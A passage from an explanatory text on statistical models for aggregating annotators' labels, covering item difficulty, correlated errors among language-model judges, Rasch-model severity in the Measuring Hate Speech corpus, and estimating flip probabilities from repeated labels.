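The multiplying model suits an item like a blurred photograph, which leaves everyone close to guessing. The subtracting model suits an item that misleads people, such as the VariErr pair with 5 cents in one sentence and five dollars in the other. A careful reader usually avoids the trap, while a careless one gets the answer wrong more often than a coin toss would. Adding a guessing parameter of 0.5 to the subtracting model rules out such traps, because accuracy can no longer fall below 0.5, and the two accuracies on the hard item become 0.87 and 0.63.

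The choice also affects which label wins. Take again the annotators with accuracies of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 who vote yes, no and no, and suppose that the item's difficulty is known:

| Item | Probability of "yes" if difficulty multiplies | Probability of "yes" if difficulty subtracts |
|---|---|---|
| Easy ($s_j=2$ or $b_j=-1$) | 0.87 | 0.49 |
| Ordinary ($s_j=1$ or $b_j=0$) | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Hard ($s_j=0.5$ or $b_j=1$) | 0.62 | 0.87 |

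In GLAD, difficulty scales all the votes on an item equally. When both categories are equally common, it changes the confidence in the winning label but affects which label wins only indirectly, through the estimates of ability. In the subtracting model, the two weaker annotators are right only 46 and 36 percent of the time on the hard item, so their "no" votes are evidence for "yes".

In practice, a handful of votes gives little information about an item's difficulty. Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, fitted subtracting models to six datasets twice, once with the true labels and once without. The two sets of ability estimates agreed closely on every dataset but one. Difficulty estimates agreed less well, and guessing parameters agreed least. An analyst can therefore trust such a model's ranking of annotators more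 than its list of the hardest items.

They also compared the inferred labels with the true ones. The table shows F1 scores, which account for both missed labels and false alarms and equal 1 when every label is right. The subtracting model here includes a parameter for difficulty but none for discrimination or guessing.

| Task | Labels per item | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | GLAD | Subtracting model |
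|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike animals | 5 | 0.812 | 0.843 | 0.824 | 0.825 |
| Music genres | 4 | 0.694 | 0.771 | 0.788 | 0.796 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 6 | 0.889 | 0.915 | 0.918 | 0.918 |
| Textual entailment | 10 | 0.917 | 0.929 | 0.926 | 0.919 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR10H) | 51 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.992 | 0.993 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR10N) | 3 | 0.912 | 0.908 | 0.912 | 0.912 |

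Using any of the three models instead of a simple majority vote usually matters more than which model is used. Dawid-Skene does best on the look-alike animals, probably because its tables record which species each person confuses. However, those tables need a lot of data. On CIFAR10N, which has ten categories and 747 annotators, Dawid-Skene had to estimate more than 67,000 error rates from about 150,000 labels, and it did slightly worse than the majority vote.

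All of these models give an annotator one level of ability, or one table of error rates, for the whole task. *Modelling Instance-Level Annotator Reliability for Natural Language Labelling Tasks* (Li, Fahlström Myrman and colleagues, 2019) instead uses neural networks to estimate each annotator's reliability on each item from the item's text. This could capture, for example, an annotator who is reliable on sentences about medicine but not on those about sport.

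### Checking the model against simulated labels

Without true labels, an analyst can still test whether a fitted model produces labels like the annotators' labels. In a posterior predictive check, the analyst draws a plausible set of parameter values from the fitted model, simulates a label wherever the real data have one, and calculates a summary statistic. After many repetitions, the analyst finds the share of simulated datasets in which the statistic is at least as large as in the real data. A share close to 0 or 1 means the model rarely reproduces this feature of the data. Han and colleagues use as statistics the number of positive votes each annotator gave and the number each item received.

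The votes per item can expose a model that ignores difficulty. Suppose two categories are equally common and five annotators label 1,000 items. Each annotator is right 98 percent of the time on half of the items and 62 percent on the other half, or 80 percent overall. Pairs of annotators then agree on 74 percent of labels. To match that rate without item difficulty, Dawid-Skene needs an accuracy of 85 percent, which is already too high. It also predicts the wrong pattern of votes:

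| Votes on an item | Real share of items | Share that Dawid-Skene predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Five to none | 50% | 44% |
| Four to one | 22% | 39% |
| Three to two | 28% | 16% |

With 1,000 items, chance would typically move the share of three-to-two splits by about one percentage point, so almost no simulated dataset would come near 28 percent.

Han and colleagues ran their checks on dentists' judgments of whether X-rays show tooth decay and on crowdworkers' judgments of textual entailment. Their 2024 abstract reports that the checks reject Dawid and Skene's model but not their own. In a later revision, however, a model with difficulty and discrimination but no guessing performed best, and no model fitted the crowdworkers' ratings well. Missing item difficulty alone therefore cannot explain why Dawid and Skene's model failed on those ratings.

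Passing these checks is weaker evidence for a model than failing them is against it, because a model with separate parameters for every item can easily reproduce the number of positive votes on each one. Han and colleagues also use leave-one-out cross-validation, which scores how well a model predicts each label from all the others. But both methods compare the model with annotators' votes, so a model can pass and still infer the wrong categories.

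### The mirror-image solution

Every two-category model without guessing has a second solution that fits the votes exactly as well. In the example with three annotators, replacing the accuracies of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 with 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4 gives "no" a probability of 0.72 from the same votes. Every annotator is then adversarial, meaning they tend to choose the opposite of the truth, and every inferred label flips. For the subtracting model, Wullschleger and colleagues show that reversing the labels and the signs of all abilities and difficulties leaves the probability of the data unchanged. More data cannot distinguish the two solutions, so the analyst has to rule one out by assumption.

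Wullschleger and colleagues start the fitting from the majority vote, which leads to the mirror-image solution only if most labels are wrong. Han and colleagues constrain the parameters to exclude adversarial annotators. The natural boundary is where sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, because an annotator's votes then carry no information. For example, someone who says "yes" to 40 percent of items at random has a sensitivity of 0.4 and a specificity of 0.6. If the sum is below 1, a "yes" from that annotator makes it more likely that the true category is "no".

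A strict constraint is a disadvantage when a few annotators do reverse the labels, for instance by misreading which button means "yes". Whitehill and colleagues instead use a prior that makes negative abilities unlikely but still possible, so GLAD can detect these annotators and use their votes in reverse. They also report that, across 50 runs, accuracy hardly depended on where the fitting started. But every run started with abilities of zero or more, so this test provides little evidence about the mirror-image solution.

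If most annotators misunderstand an instruction in the same way, starting the estimation from the majority vote leads to the wrong solution, and the few who understood the instruction appear adversarial. People with a legitimate minority view can also appear adversarial, and Wullschleger and colleagues warn that ability estimates may be biased against them. Avoiding that bias requires a model that allows an item to have more than one correct label, because a better starting point would still lead to a single answer.

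### When annotators share their mistakes

Conditional independence is the assumption most likely to mislead an analyst, because these models estimate accuracy from agreement. Suppose annotator A is right 90 percent of the time. B and C are each right 70 percent of the time, and they misread the guidelines in the same way and always give the same label. "Yes" and "no" are equally common, and mistakes are equally likely in both categories.

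Dawid-Skene fits these votes perfectly by estimating that B and C are 100 percent accurate. A agrees with them when all three are right or all three are wrong, which happens on 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66 percent of items, so A's estimated accuracy is 66 percent. The model therefore gives the best annotator the lowest accuracy and uses B and C's shared reading as the true category. A predictive check cannot reveal the problem, because the simulated votes have the same pattern as the real ones.

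A fourth annotator, D, can expose it. If D is also right 90 percent of the time and errs independently of the others, A and D agree on 82 percent of items. But if B and C were always right, A and D would each be right on 66 percent of items and agree on only 55 percent. The analyst should therefore include each pair's agreement rate in the predictive check. Counting each annotator's positive votes would not reveal the problem, since all four say "yes" half the time.

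Recent attempts to relax the assumption mostly concern language models as annotators. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) adds a term for each pair of annotators that raises or lowers the probability that both vote "yes". In the more flexible version, these terms can depend on the item's true label.

In their example, three annotators vote no, yes and yes. Assuming independence gives "yes" a probability of 0.968, even with the correct error rates for each annotator. The correct probability is 0.038, because the first and third annotators nearly always vote together, and this rare split is 25 times as likely when the truth is "no". The example is extreme, since the first and third annotators say "yes" mostly when the truth is "no", and this pattern of votes occurs on only about one item in 400.

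The gains on real data are more moderate. With six language models as annotators, the flexible version was more accurate than a weighted vote that assumes independence:

| Task | Weighted vote | With pair terms |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a passage answers a question | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Whether a comment is toxic | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Whether a summary is correct | 0.61 | 0.68 |

Six annotators form 15 pairs, and all six labelled every item. The 164 crowdworkers in the entailment data of Wullschleger and colleagues form 13,366 pairs, many of which may share few or no items. A human labelling project of that size would need a simpler structure, such as one shared tendency for each group of annotators with the same training.

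Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much information shared errors can destroy. Nine language models labelled 1,000 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI, with the majority of 100 human labels as the truth. The average correlation $r$ between two models' errors was 0.39. For $n$ annotators, the effective number of independent votes is

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

which gives 2.18 for the nine models. Their majority vote was right on 72 percent of items. Kohli's simulation of independent models with the same error rates reached about 94 percent. Dawid-Skene and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11 percent of such gaps across four datasets, even with access to the correct answers.

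Kohli attributes only 6.8 percent of the gap to item difficulty, but measures difficulty by how much people disagreed on an item. A sentence pair that is clear to people but misleads every model would not count as difficult. Some of the remaining gap may therefore come from items that are difficult for the models.

Kohli reports 5.79 effective votes for human annotators on the same data. This comparison favours people because the human majority defines the truth, so any mistake most people share counts as correct.

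Items with known answers are a partial remedy. Whitehill and colleagues suggest fixing the true labels of such items during fitting, so that they anchor the estimates of ability. With 100 known answers, the estimated accuracies of A, B and C would be about 90, 70 and 70 percent. But the model would still treat B's and C's votes as independent. If A votes "yes" and they vote "no", it gives "yes" a probability of 0.62, when the correct figure is 0.79. To correct this, the analyst has to count B and C's shared vote once or add a term for the pair.

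## Separating annotator severity from item content on rating scales

The models in the previous section infer which category an item belongs to. Many projects instead measure how much of some quality an item has by asking annotators to rate it on an ordered scale, for example from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". An annotator's severity, or how much of the quality they require before giving a high rating, affects the items' scores. When a different small group of annotators rates each item, severity also affects how the items rank. The many-facet Rasch model estimates each annotator's severity and removes it from the items' scores.

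### The many-facet Rasch model

John Linacre developed the model in the late 1980s for tests that human judges mark, extending earlier work by the Danish statistician Georg Rasch. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*, applied it to hate speech. The model describes the choice between two neighbouring answers. If $P_k$ is the probability that annotator $i$ gives answer $k$ to question $q$ about item $j$, then

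$$\log\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = h_j - d_q - \lambda_i - \tau_{qk}$$

Here $h_j$ is the item's position on the scale, such as how hateful a comment is. The question's difficulty $d_q$ is how extreme an item must be before it gets high answers to that question. Unlike the item difficulty of earlier sections, $d_q$ is unrelated to error. The annotator's severity is $\lambda_i$, and the threshold $\tau_{qk}$ is the extra step needed to get from answer $k-1$ to answer $k$.

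The term "severity" comes from exam grading, where a severe examiner rarely gives high marks. On a hate-speech scale, a severe annotator therefore calls *fewer* comments hateful.

A yes-or-no question has only one threshold. With the threshold and the question's difficulty both set to 0, the log-odds of "yes" are the item's position minus the annotator's severity:

| Item's position | Probability of "yes" at severity 1 | Probability of "yes" at severity −1 |
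|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

With three answers (disagree, neutral, agree) and thresholds of −1 and 1, the severe annotator answers "agree" to the item at 1 with probability 0.21, and the lenient annotator does so with probability 0.72.

The model has no parameters for discrimination or guessing, so it can't capture differences in how well annotators tell items apart. As in the earlier models, an item's position also includes any misreading that all annotators share.

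### Comparing annotators who label different items

Suppose annotators A and B answer the same yes-or-no question about the same comment, and exactly one of them says "yes". The model gives the odds that it was B:

$$\frac{P(\text{B yes, A no})}{P(\text{A yes, B no})} = \frac{e^{h_j-\lambda_B}}{e^{h_j-\lambda_A}} = e^{\lambda_A-\lambda_B}$$

The comment's position cancels out when two annotators' ratings of it are compared. If A has severity 1 and B has severity −1, B says "yes" in 88 percent of their disagreements, whether the comments are mild or extreme. An analyst can therefore estimate the difference in severity without knowing how hateful any comment is.

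Two annotators who share no comments can still be compared through a third who shares comments with each of them. Say A and B disagree on 50 comments, and B alone says "yes" to 44 of them. A is then more severe than B by the logarithm of 44/6, or 1.99. On another set of comments, B and C disagree 50 times, and B alone says "yes" 36 times, which makes C more severe than B by 0.94. A is therefore more severe than C by 1.05. The variances of the two links add, so their standard errors of 0.44 and 0.31 give a standard error of 0.54 for the comparison between A and C.

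If no chain of shared comments connects two groups of annotators, their severities are not comparable. Adding 1 to every severity in one group and to the position of every comment it labelled leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the ratings fit equally well whether that group is more severe or received milder comments.

### Fit statistics

An annotator can be severe and still fit the model well. Fit statistics measure something else, namely how far an annotator's answers stray from what the model predicts, given that annotator's severity. The most common is the infit mean-square:

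$$\text{infit} = \frac{\sum (y - E)^2}{\sum V}$$

For each answer, $y$ is the answer as a number, $E$ is the average answer that the model predicts and $V$ is the variance it predicts around that average. The expected value is 1. In this example, three annotators with a severity of 0 answer a yes-or-no question about six comments:

| Comment's position | −2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Infit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
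| Predicted probability of "yes" | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 | |
| Annotator D | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | 0.61 |
| Annotator E | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes | 1.45 |
| Annotator F | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | 2.83 |

Annotators D, E and F each say "yes" three times, so the model gives them the same severity. D's answers are more orderly than the model predicts, while E's are erratic. F calls the mildest comments hateful and the worst ones harmless, perhaps because F mixed up the buttons or understands the question differently.

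Someone who tossed a coin for each answer would have an average infit of about 1.7 on these comments. F's infit is worse than that, even though F's answers follow a consistent pattern.

### The Measuring Hate Speech corpus

Kennedy and colleagues' project, Measuring Hate Speech, is the largest application of the model to annotation described here. *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) reports that 11,143 workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk labelled 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. Each worker saw 26 comments and received $7, and the median time per worker was 49 minutes.

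The workers answered up to ten questions about each comment. Most had five possible answers.

| Question | What a high answer means | Difficulty | Infit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | The comment is negative | −2.62 | 1.04 |
| Respect | It is disrespectful to the group | −2.26 | 0.94 |
| Attack or defend | It attacks the group | −1.10 | 1.05 |
| Insult | It insults the group | −0.94 | 0.96 |
| Status | It calls the group inferior | −0.51 | 1.04 |
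| Dehumanise | It dehumanises the group | 0.61 | 1.09 |
| Humiliate | It humiliates the group | 0.63 | 1.10 |
| Hate speech | It meets a given definition of hate speech | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Violence | It calls for violence against the group | 2.22 | 0.91 |
| Genocide | It calls for killing a large part of the group | 3.11 | 0.85 |

The order is close to what the researchers expected when they designed the questions. On the resulting scale, "I'm bi. And a good listener if you need a friend" scores −2.99, a comment abusing an immigrant for not learning the language scores 1.18, and a demand to deport or kill the members of an ethnic group scores 2.69. The scale is less precise at the top, where the comments the researchers had picked as examples of two levels of hatefulness, violence and genocide, got similar average scores.

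To link the annotators, Kennedy and colleagues gave each annotator six of these example comments and 20 others. Four annotators rated each ordinary comment, while each example received 500 to 1,200 ratings. In the resulting network, which links each annotator to the comments they rated, no two points were more than six links apart.

Kennedy and colleagues show the spread of severity as a histogram and report a reliability of 0.94, so the standard deviation of the estimated severities is about four times the typical error of one estimate. This reliability is probably too high, because the model treats an annotator's ten answers about a comment as independent after adjusting for severity. Someone who misses a sarcastic remark is likely to get several answers wrong together. Kennedy and colleagues list a model that allows for dependence between ratings as a future improvement.

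Agreement on the ten questions was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha below 0.5 on every one, as Sachdeva and colleagues report in the corpus paper. Kennedy and colleagues do not regard this as a fault, since annotators with different severities ought to give different ratings. They want each annotator to be consistent instead, and they removed many who were not:

- They removed annotators with an infit above 1.9 or below 0.37, and those who marked fewer than 20 percent of their comments as being about an identity group. These two rules left 8,472 annotators.
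- They also removed people who skipped too many demographic questions, finished too fast, submitted too often from one internet address, appeared to be outside the United States or had an extreme severity. This left 7,619, so the rules removed 31.6 percent of the annotators in total.

The corpus paper gives 8,472 as the number left after all the rules, with 39,565 comments.

The 20 percent rule is the easiest to defend. At least six of each annotator's 26 comments were known to be about a group, so anyone who marked a group in fewer than 20 percent of them had missed at least one. Annotators also had a reason to miss them, because marking no group let them skip nearly all the remaining questions. Many annotators marked a group in only one of their 26 comments.

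Removing annotators for extreme severity is harder to justify in a model designed to correct for severity. It makes sense for annotators who gave almost the same answer throughout, since the model cannot estimate their severity precisely. But removing annotators for extreme severity also narrows the reported spread of severity.

The good infit values for the ten questions in the table describe only the annotators who remained in the final model. The researchers refitted the model several times, each time removing more annotators and merging answer options that people did not use consistently.

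### Language models as annotators

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, placed nine language models on this scale in August 2026. They fixed the comments' positions and the questions' difficulties at the values from human ratings, then estimated each model's severity from its answers about the 70 example comments. All nine were less severe than the median person. GPT-5.4 came closest, at −0.18, while GPT-OSS 120B was at −0.76 and Llama 3.3 70B was below −1. A model at −0.76 has about twice the odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers as an annotator at 0.

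Across a larger set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to rate more severely, and so were closer to people in severity. The correlation between capability and severity was 0.52, so capability accounts for about a quarter of the variation in severity.

A single severity estimate for each annotator hides opposite tendencies on different questions. When Sachdeva and Boudol let each model's severity vary by question, all nine models were more likely to answer "yes" to the hate-speech question than their overall severity predicted. They were generally less likely to do so on dehumanisation, violence and genocide. For example, 65 percent of people but 22 percent of the models labelled a comment telling an immigrant to learn the language as dehumanising. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that the models read the most serious questions more literally than people do.

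Severity also depended on the questionnaire. Reversing the order of the questions made most of the models more severe, and the change was significant for four. GPT-OSS 120B's severity shifted by 0.61, which was most of its distance from 0. But the reversed version also leaves out an example from the dehumanisation question ("by comparing them to an animal"), so order may not explain the whole change.

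Sachdeva and Boudol then built a scale from the models' ratings alone. It ranked 5,990 comments much as the human scale did, with a rank correlation of 0.92. But the thresholds for the dehumanisation, violence and genocide questions were out of order. If the threshold for "strongly agree" is lower than the one for "agree", "agree" is never the most likely answer, and the five answers do not work as a five-step scale. Measuring agreement among the models would not have revealed this, since their alpha for the violence question was 0.76.

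*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, October 2026) examines the differences in ratings that remain after a Rasch model accounts for rater severity. The researchers had 17 small open-weight language models rate 1,600 news summaries from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the source, fluency and relevance. Eight people had already rated the same summaries. The researchers fitted one Rasch model to the people's ratings and another to the language models' ratings, then calculated how far, on average, each summary's ratings on each dimension fell from the Rasch predictions.

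| Comparison | Correlation in estimated quality | Correlation in distance from prediction |
|---|---|---|
| All eight people and all 17 models | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Three experts and the seven largest models | 0.69 | 0.09 |

The experts and the larger models agreed much more about quality, but no more about which ratings were hard to predict. The language models' ratings were least predictable for consistency, which requires checking a summary against its source, while people's ratings were least predictable for coherence. Leaving out annotators with poor fit barely changed the results.

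Noise may partly explain the low correlation, because each human value rests on only eight ratings. Cong and colleagues could estimate how much by splitting the people into two panels and correlating the panels' values. If the two panels also correlated at only about 0.1, we could conclude little about language models from the result.

### Whether to remove misfitting annotators

Sachdeva and Boudol explain that in the Rasch tradition, the data should fit the model, and poor fit is a sign that something is wrong with the questions, the annotators or the concept. Outside this tradition, analysts usually change a statistical model that fits badly.

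This rule keeps annotators comparable. If some annotators were sharper than others, the item's position would no longer cancel out when an analyst compared two annotators. A sharp annotator could say "yes" more often than a dull one on hateful comments and less often on mild ones, so neither would be consistently more severe. Kennedy and colleagues chose a Rasch model to avoid this, because they want a scale that keeps its meaning when later projects use other annotators and other comments.

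The objection to fit rules is that a misfitting annotator may have a coherent view that few others share. In *Modeling Multi-Rater Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT*, Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues (2026) make the same argument against majority voting, which they say can suppress minority perspectives. In their study, ten people judged whether each of 3,000 social media comments on immigration was racist. One said "yes" to 379 comments and another to 1,575. Severity alone could produce that gap, but their model, which allowed for a single scale, sorted the ten into two groups with different scales. The scales had a correlation of 0.60, and disagreement was concentrated on politically charged language. If one group had been much smaller, a single Rasch scale would mostly have reflected the larger one, and members of the smaller group would have tended to fit worse.

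Fit rules can also miss large differences in interpretation. Suppose each of the six positions in the infit example has as many comments about one group as about others, and an annotator's severity is −2 for comments about that group and 2 for the rest. The model would estimate an overall severity of 0, and infit would average about 1.3, so the annotator would easily pass Kennedy and colleagues' rule.

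An infit cutoff is therefore a poor way to tell carelessness from a minority view. A project that keeps the labels of the annotators it removes can check for a shared view by splitting those annotators into two random halves and comparing the halves' average ratings on comments that many of them saw, such as the 70 examples in Measuring Hate Speech. If they answered at random, each half's averages will vary little from comment to comment. If both halves rank the comments in the same way, and differently from everyone else, the cutoff has removed people who share a reading of the comments. They could still have misunderstood the instructions in the same way, so the analyst would have to ask some of them for their reasons.

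### Testing whether severity changes with the kind of item

The simplest test is to estimate an annotator's severity separately for two kinds of item while holding the items' positions fixed. Suppose someone's severity is −0.3 for comments about women and 0.5 for other comments, with standard errors of 0.25 and 0.20. The difference is 0.8 with a standard error of 0.32, which puts it 2.5 standard errors from zero. This annotator's odds of giving the higher answer are 2.2 times as high for comments about women as for other comments that are equally hateful.

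The analyst can instead add a term to the model for each combination of annotator $i$ and kind of item $m$:

$$\log\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = h_j - d_q - \lambda_i - \beta_{im} - \tau_{qk}$$

A positive $\beta_{im}$ means that the annotator sets a higher bar for that kind of item than usual. With 26 comments per person these estimates are rough, so it helps to pool annotators who have something in common. For a yes-or-no question, an analyst can do this with the mixed logistic regression introduced earlier:

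```
glmer(yes ~ about_group * in_group + (1 | item) +
      (1 + about_group | annotator),
      family = binomial, data = labels)
```

Here `about_group` is 1 for comments about a certain group, and `in_group` is 1 for annotators who belong to it. Their interaction shows whether members judge comments about their own group by a different standard. The term `(1 + about_group | annotator)` lets each annotator's severity change by a different amount when a comment is about the group. Without it, the standard error of the interaction would be too small.

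*Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) applies all three approaches (separate estimates, terms for individual annotators and terms for groups) to the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. Annotators were more likely to see elements of hate speech in comments about their own racial group than in equally hateful comments about other groups. The researchers call this "sensitivity" rather than "bias", which would imply that a correct answer exists.

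These tests detect only differences between annotators. If everyone sets a higher bar for comments about one group, the statistical model gives those comments lower positions on the scale. This complicates Sachdeva and Boudol's finding that all nine language models set a lower bar for comments about Muslims than the models' overall severity predicted. The finding relies on positions estimated from human ratings, and few of the human annotators were Muslim. If people are less sensitive to hatred of groups they don't belong to, the human scale puts these comments too low, and a language model that rated them accurately would appear to set too low a bar. That cannot be the whole explanation, because most of the human annotators were also straight, yet the language models generally set a higher bar for comments about gay people. Ratings of the same comments by enough Muslim and gay annotators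 would show how much of each difference comes from the human scale.

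## Measuring situational noise with repeated labels

A Rasch model accounts for an annotator's general severity, but its residuals still mix temporary lapses with the annotator's stable views of particular items. Separating the two requires a second label from the same person for the same item, which Chew and colleagues' "trial" term does not provide.

Annotation projects rarely ask annotators to label the same item twice. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported how often annotators agreed with themselves. One researcher interviewed by Harvey and colleagues responded to the idea of repeat labeling with "Like, check over your own work?"

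Abercrombie and colleagues took 50 items from each of four datasets and had the same crowdworkers label them twice, two weeks apart. Of the 30 people who began, 16 finished both rounds of all four tasks.

| Task | Possible labels | Agreement with own earlier label | Agreement between annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 2 | 74.4% | 68.3% |
| Sentiment | 3 | 69.2% | 63.6% |
| Textual entailment | 3 | 72.6% | 58.6% |
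| Whether an expression refers to something | 2 | 80.5% | 76.2% |
| All four | | 74.2% | 66.7% |

If lapses were the only source of disagreement and everyone lapsed equally often, two people would agree with each other as often as one person agrees with themselves. Only the gap between the last two columns, 7.5 percentage points overall, is evidence that annotators hold consistently different views.

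### From self-disagreement to a flip probability

In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) convert self-disagreement into an error rate for single labels. They define an annotator's primary label for an item as the one the annotator would give most often if they labeled it many times without remembering earlier answers. The flip probability $p$ is the chance that any one label differs from the primary label.

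With yes-or-no labels, an annotator's two answers differ when exactly one of them is a flip. This can happen in two ways, each with probability $p(1-p)$, so the rate of self-disagreement is

$$r = 2p(1-p)$$

Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{1-\sqrt{1-2r}}{2}$$

In the offensive-language task, the self-disagreement rate $r$ is 1 − 0.744 = 0.256, so the probability $p$ that an annotator departs from their usual answer is about 0.15, or one in seven. The rate $r$ is nearly twice $p$ because either of the two labels can be the unusual one.

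The same reasoning covers two different annotators. If they share a primary label, they disagree when exactly one of them flips, which again has probability $r$. If their primary labels differ, they disagree when neither flips or both do, which has probability $1-r$. Let $d$ be the share of annotator pairs with different primary labels, averaged over items. Disagreement between annotators is then

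$$D = (1-d)\,r + d\,(1-r) = r + d(1-2r)$$

For offensive language, $D$ is 0.317, so $d$ is 0.061/0.488, or about 0.125. Pairs of annotators disagreed nearly a third of the time, but their primary labels differed only about one time in eight. If all primary labels had matched, lapses alone would have made pairs disagree 25.6 percent of the time.

For the two tasks with three labels, the calculation also has to assume that a flip is equally likely to land on either of the other labels. The results are then:

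| Task | Flip probability $p$ | Pairs with stably different labels $d$ |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Textual entailment | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Whether an expression refers to something | 0.11 | 0.07 |

Abercrombie and colleagues expected social tasks such as offensive language to be more subjective than linguistic ones, but entailment has the highest estimate of stable difference. But with 50 items per task, the estimates of $d$ for offensive language and entailment have standard errors of up to about 0.06, so the ranking of tasks is uncertain.

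The researchers also picked items on which the datasets' original annotators had disagreed, so these rates don't apply to the datasets as a whole, where most items are probably easier.

### When annotators do not flip equally often

The formula for $d$ holds only if all annotators are equally likely to flip on a given item. Suppose all annotators have the same primary label for a comment, but half never flip and the other half flip 30 percent of the time. Self-disagreement averages 0.21, but disagreement between annotators is 0.255. The formula turns this gap into a $d$ of 0.08, even though the annotators all have the same primary label.

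In the experiment, the 16 annotators were about equally consistent overall. Their self-agreement ranged from 67.5 to 81.5 percent, a spread not much wider than chance would produce with 200 items each. But they may have wavered on different items. For offensive language, flip probabilities that average 0.20 across annotators, with a standard deviation of 0.17, would reproduce both observed rates without any stable differences. The data behind the estimate of one pair in eight are therefore also compatible with no stable differences. The estimate could also be too low if settled views differ mostly on the items where people waver most.

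Variation between items affects $p$ as well. An average flip probability of 0.15 is the lowest that fits a self-disagreement of 0.256. If annotators always repeated their label on half of the items and labeled the rest by coin toss, self-disagreement would be about the same, but the average flip probability would be about 0.26.

Some direct evidence suggests that people change their answers more often when their preferences are weaker. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people chose between pairs of chatbot responses and repeated 75 of the choices three days later. They preferred the same response again in 74 percent of the 46 cases where they had first called it much better, and in 59 percent of the 29 cases where they had called it slightly better. With so few comparisons, chance could account for the difference. A larger project that asks annotators how sure they are could test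 this and estimate a separate flip probability for each level of confidence.

### Can the two scores tell subjective items from ambiguous ones?

Abercrombie and colleagues hoped that agreement within and between annotators would together reveal why people disagree about an item. They proposed a grid, the reliability-stability matrix:

| | Low agreement between annotators | High agreement between annotators |
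|---|---|---|
| **High self-agreement** | Subjective item, with varied but stable views | Straightforward item |
| **Low self-agreement** | Ambiguous or difficult item, or poor work | Systematic errors, or a change in values over time |

Of the 200 items, 40 percent fell in the grid's straightforward cell, 36.5 percent in the ambiguous cell and 14.5 percent in the subjective cell. To test the grid, two postdoctoral researchers read the items and labeled each as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, resolving disagreements with a third. The resulting three groups did not differ significantly in the two agreement scores (p = 0.26).

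The test relied on a weak standard. Before discussion, the two researchers' agreement on these categories ranged from a kappa of 0.02 to 0.47, depending on the task. The item scores were noisy too. With 16 annotators, an item's self-agreement has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, while the observed standard deviation across all items was 16. Roughly two fifths of the variance between items was therefore due to chance, and many items were probably assigned to the wrong cell.

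A larger study might still fail, because ambiguity doesn't always make annotators inconsistent. An annotator may notice only one reading of an ambiguous sentence, and the same one two weeks later. And a clear remark may be so close to someone's threshold for offence that their answer changes from day to day. Harvey and colleagues recommend repeated labels for distinguishing ambiguity from subjectivity, but this experiment does not support that use. Repeated labels can show how much of the disagreement is unstable, but to find out why, an analyst has to read the items or ask the annotators.

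### Removing flips from a test set

Gordon and colleagues developed the flip probability to correct classifier scores. Developers usually test a toxicity classifier against the majority label for each comment, which hides how many people would object to its decisions. Scoring it against every individual label understates its performance, because annotators' slips count against it. Their method, the disagreement deconvolution, aims to score the classifier against each annotator's primary label.

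Suppose a share $q$ of annotators call a comment toxic, and $q^*$ is the share for whom "toxic" is the primary label. A "toxic" label comes either from someone in the second group who did not flip or from someone outside it who did, so

$$q = q^*(1-p) + (1-q^*)p \quad\text{and}\quad q^* = \frac{q-p}{1-2p}$$

Flips pull a split towards 50–50, and the correction moves it back.

Gordon and colleagues applied this to 1.8 million comments from Jigsaw, a Google unit. The data included 100,696 repeats, but very few for any particular comment, so the researchers pooled comments with similar vote shares and estimated one flip probability for each pool. Where 55 to 60 percent of annotators had called a comment toxic, annotators contradicted themselves 29.1 percent of the time, which gives a $p$ of 0.176. A vote of six to four then becomes a split of 65 to 35. (The paper's worked example instead gives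 54 and 28 percent, with 18 percent left over as non-primary labels. This does not follow from its formula, but dropping the leftover part gives 66 to 34, so the discrepancy hardly matters.)

The paper's best-known result is that a toxicity score falls from 0.95 to 0.73. The score is the ROC AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen non-toxic one. But the two numbers belong to different classifiers. The 0.95 is the published score of a real model, while the 0.73 is for an ideal classifier that always gives the majority answer:

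| What the ideal classifier is scored against | ROC AUC |
|---|---|
| Majority labels | 1.00 |
| Individual labels as annotators gave them | 0.70 |
| Estimated primary labels | 0.73 |

A like-for-like comparison gives a similar result. One real model scored 0.973 against majority labels and 0.726 against estimated primary labels.

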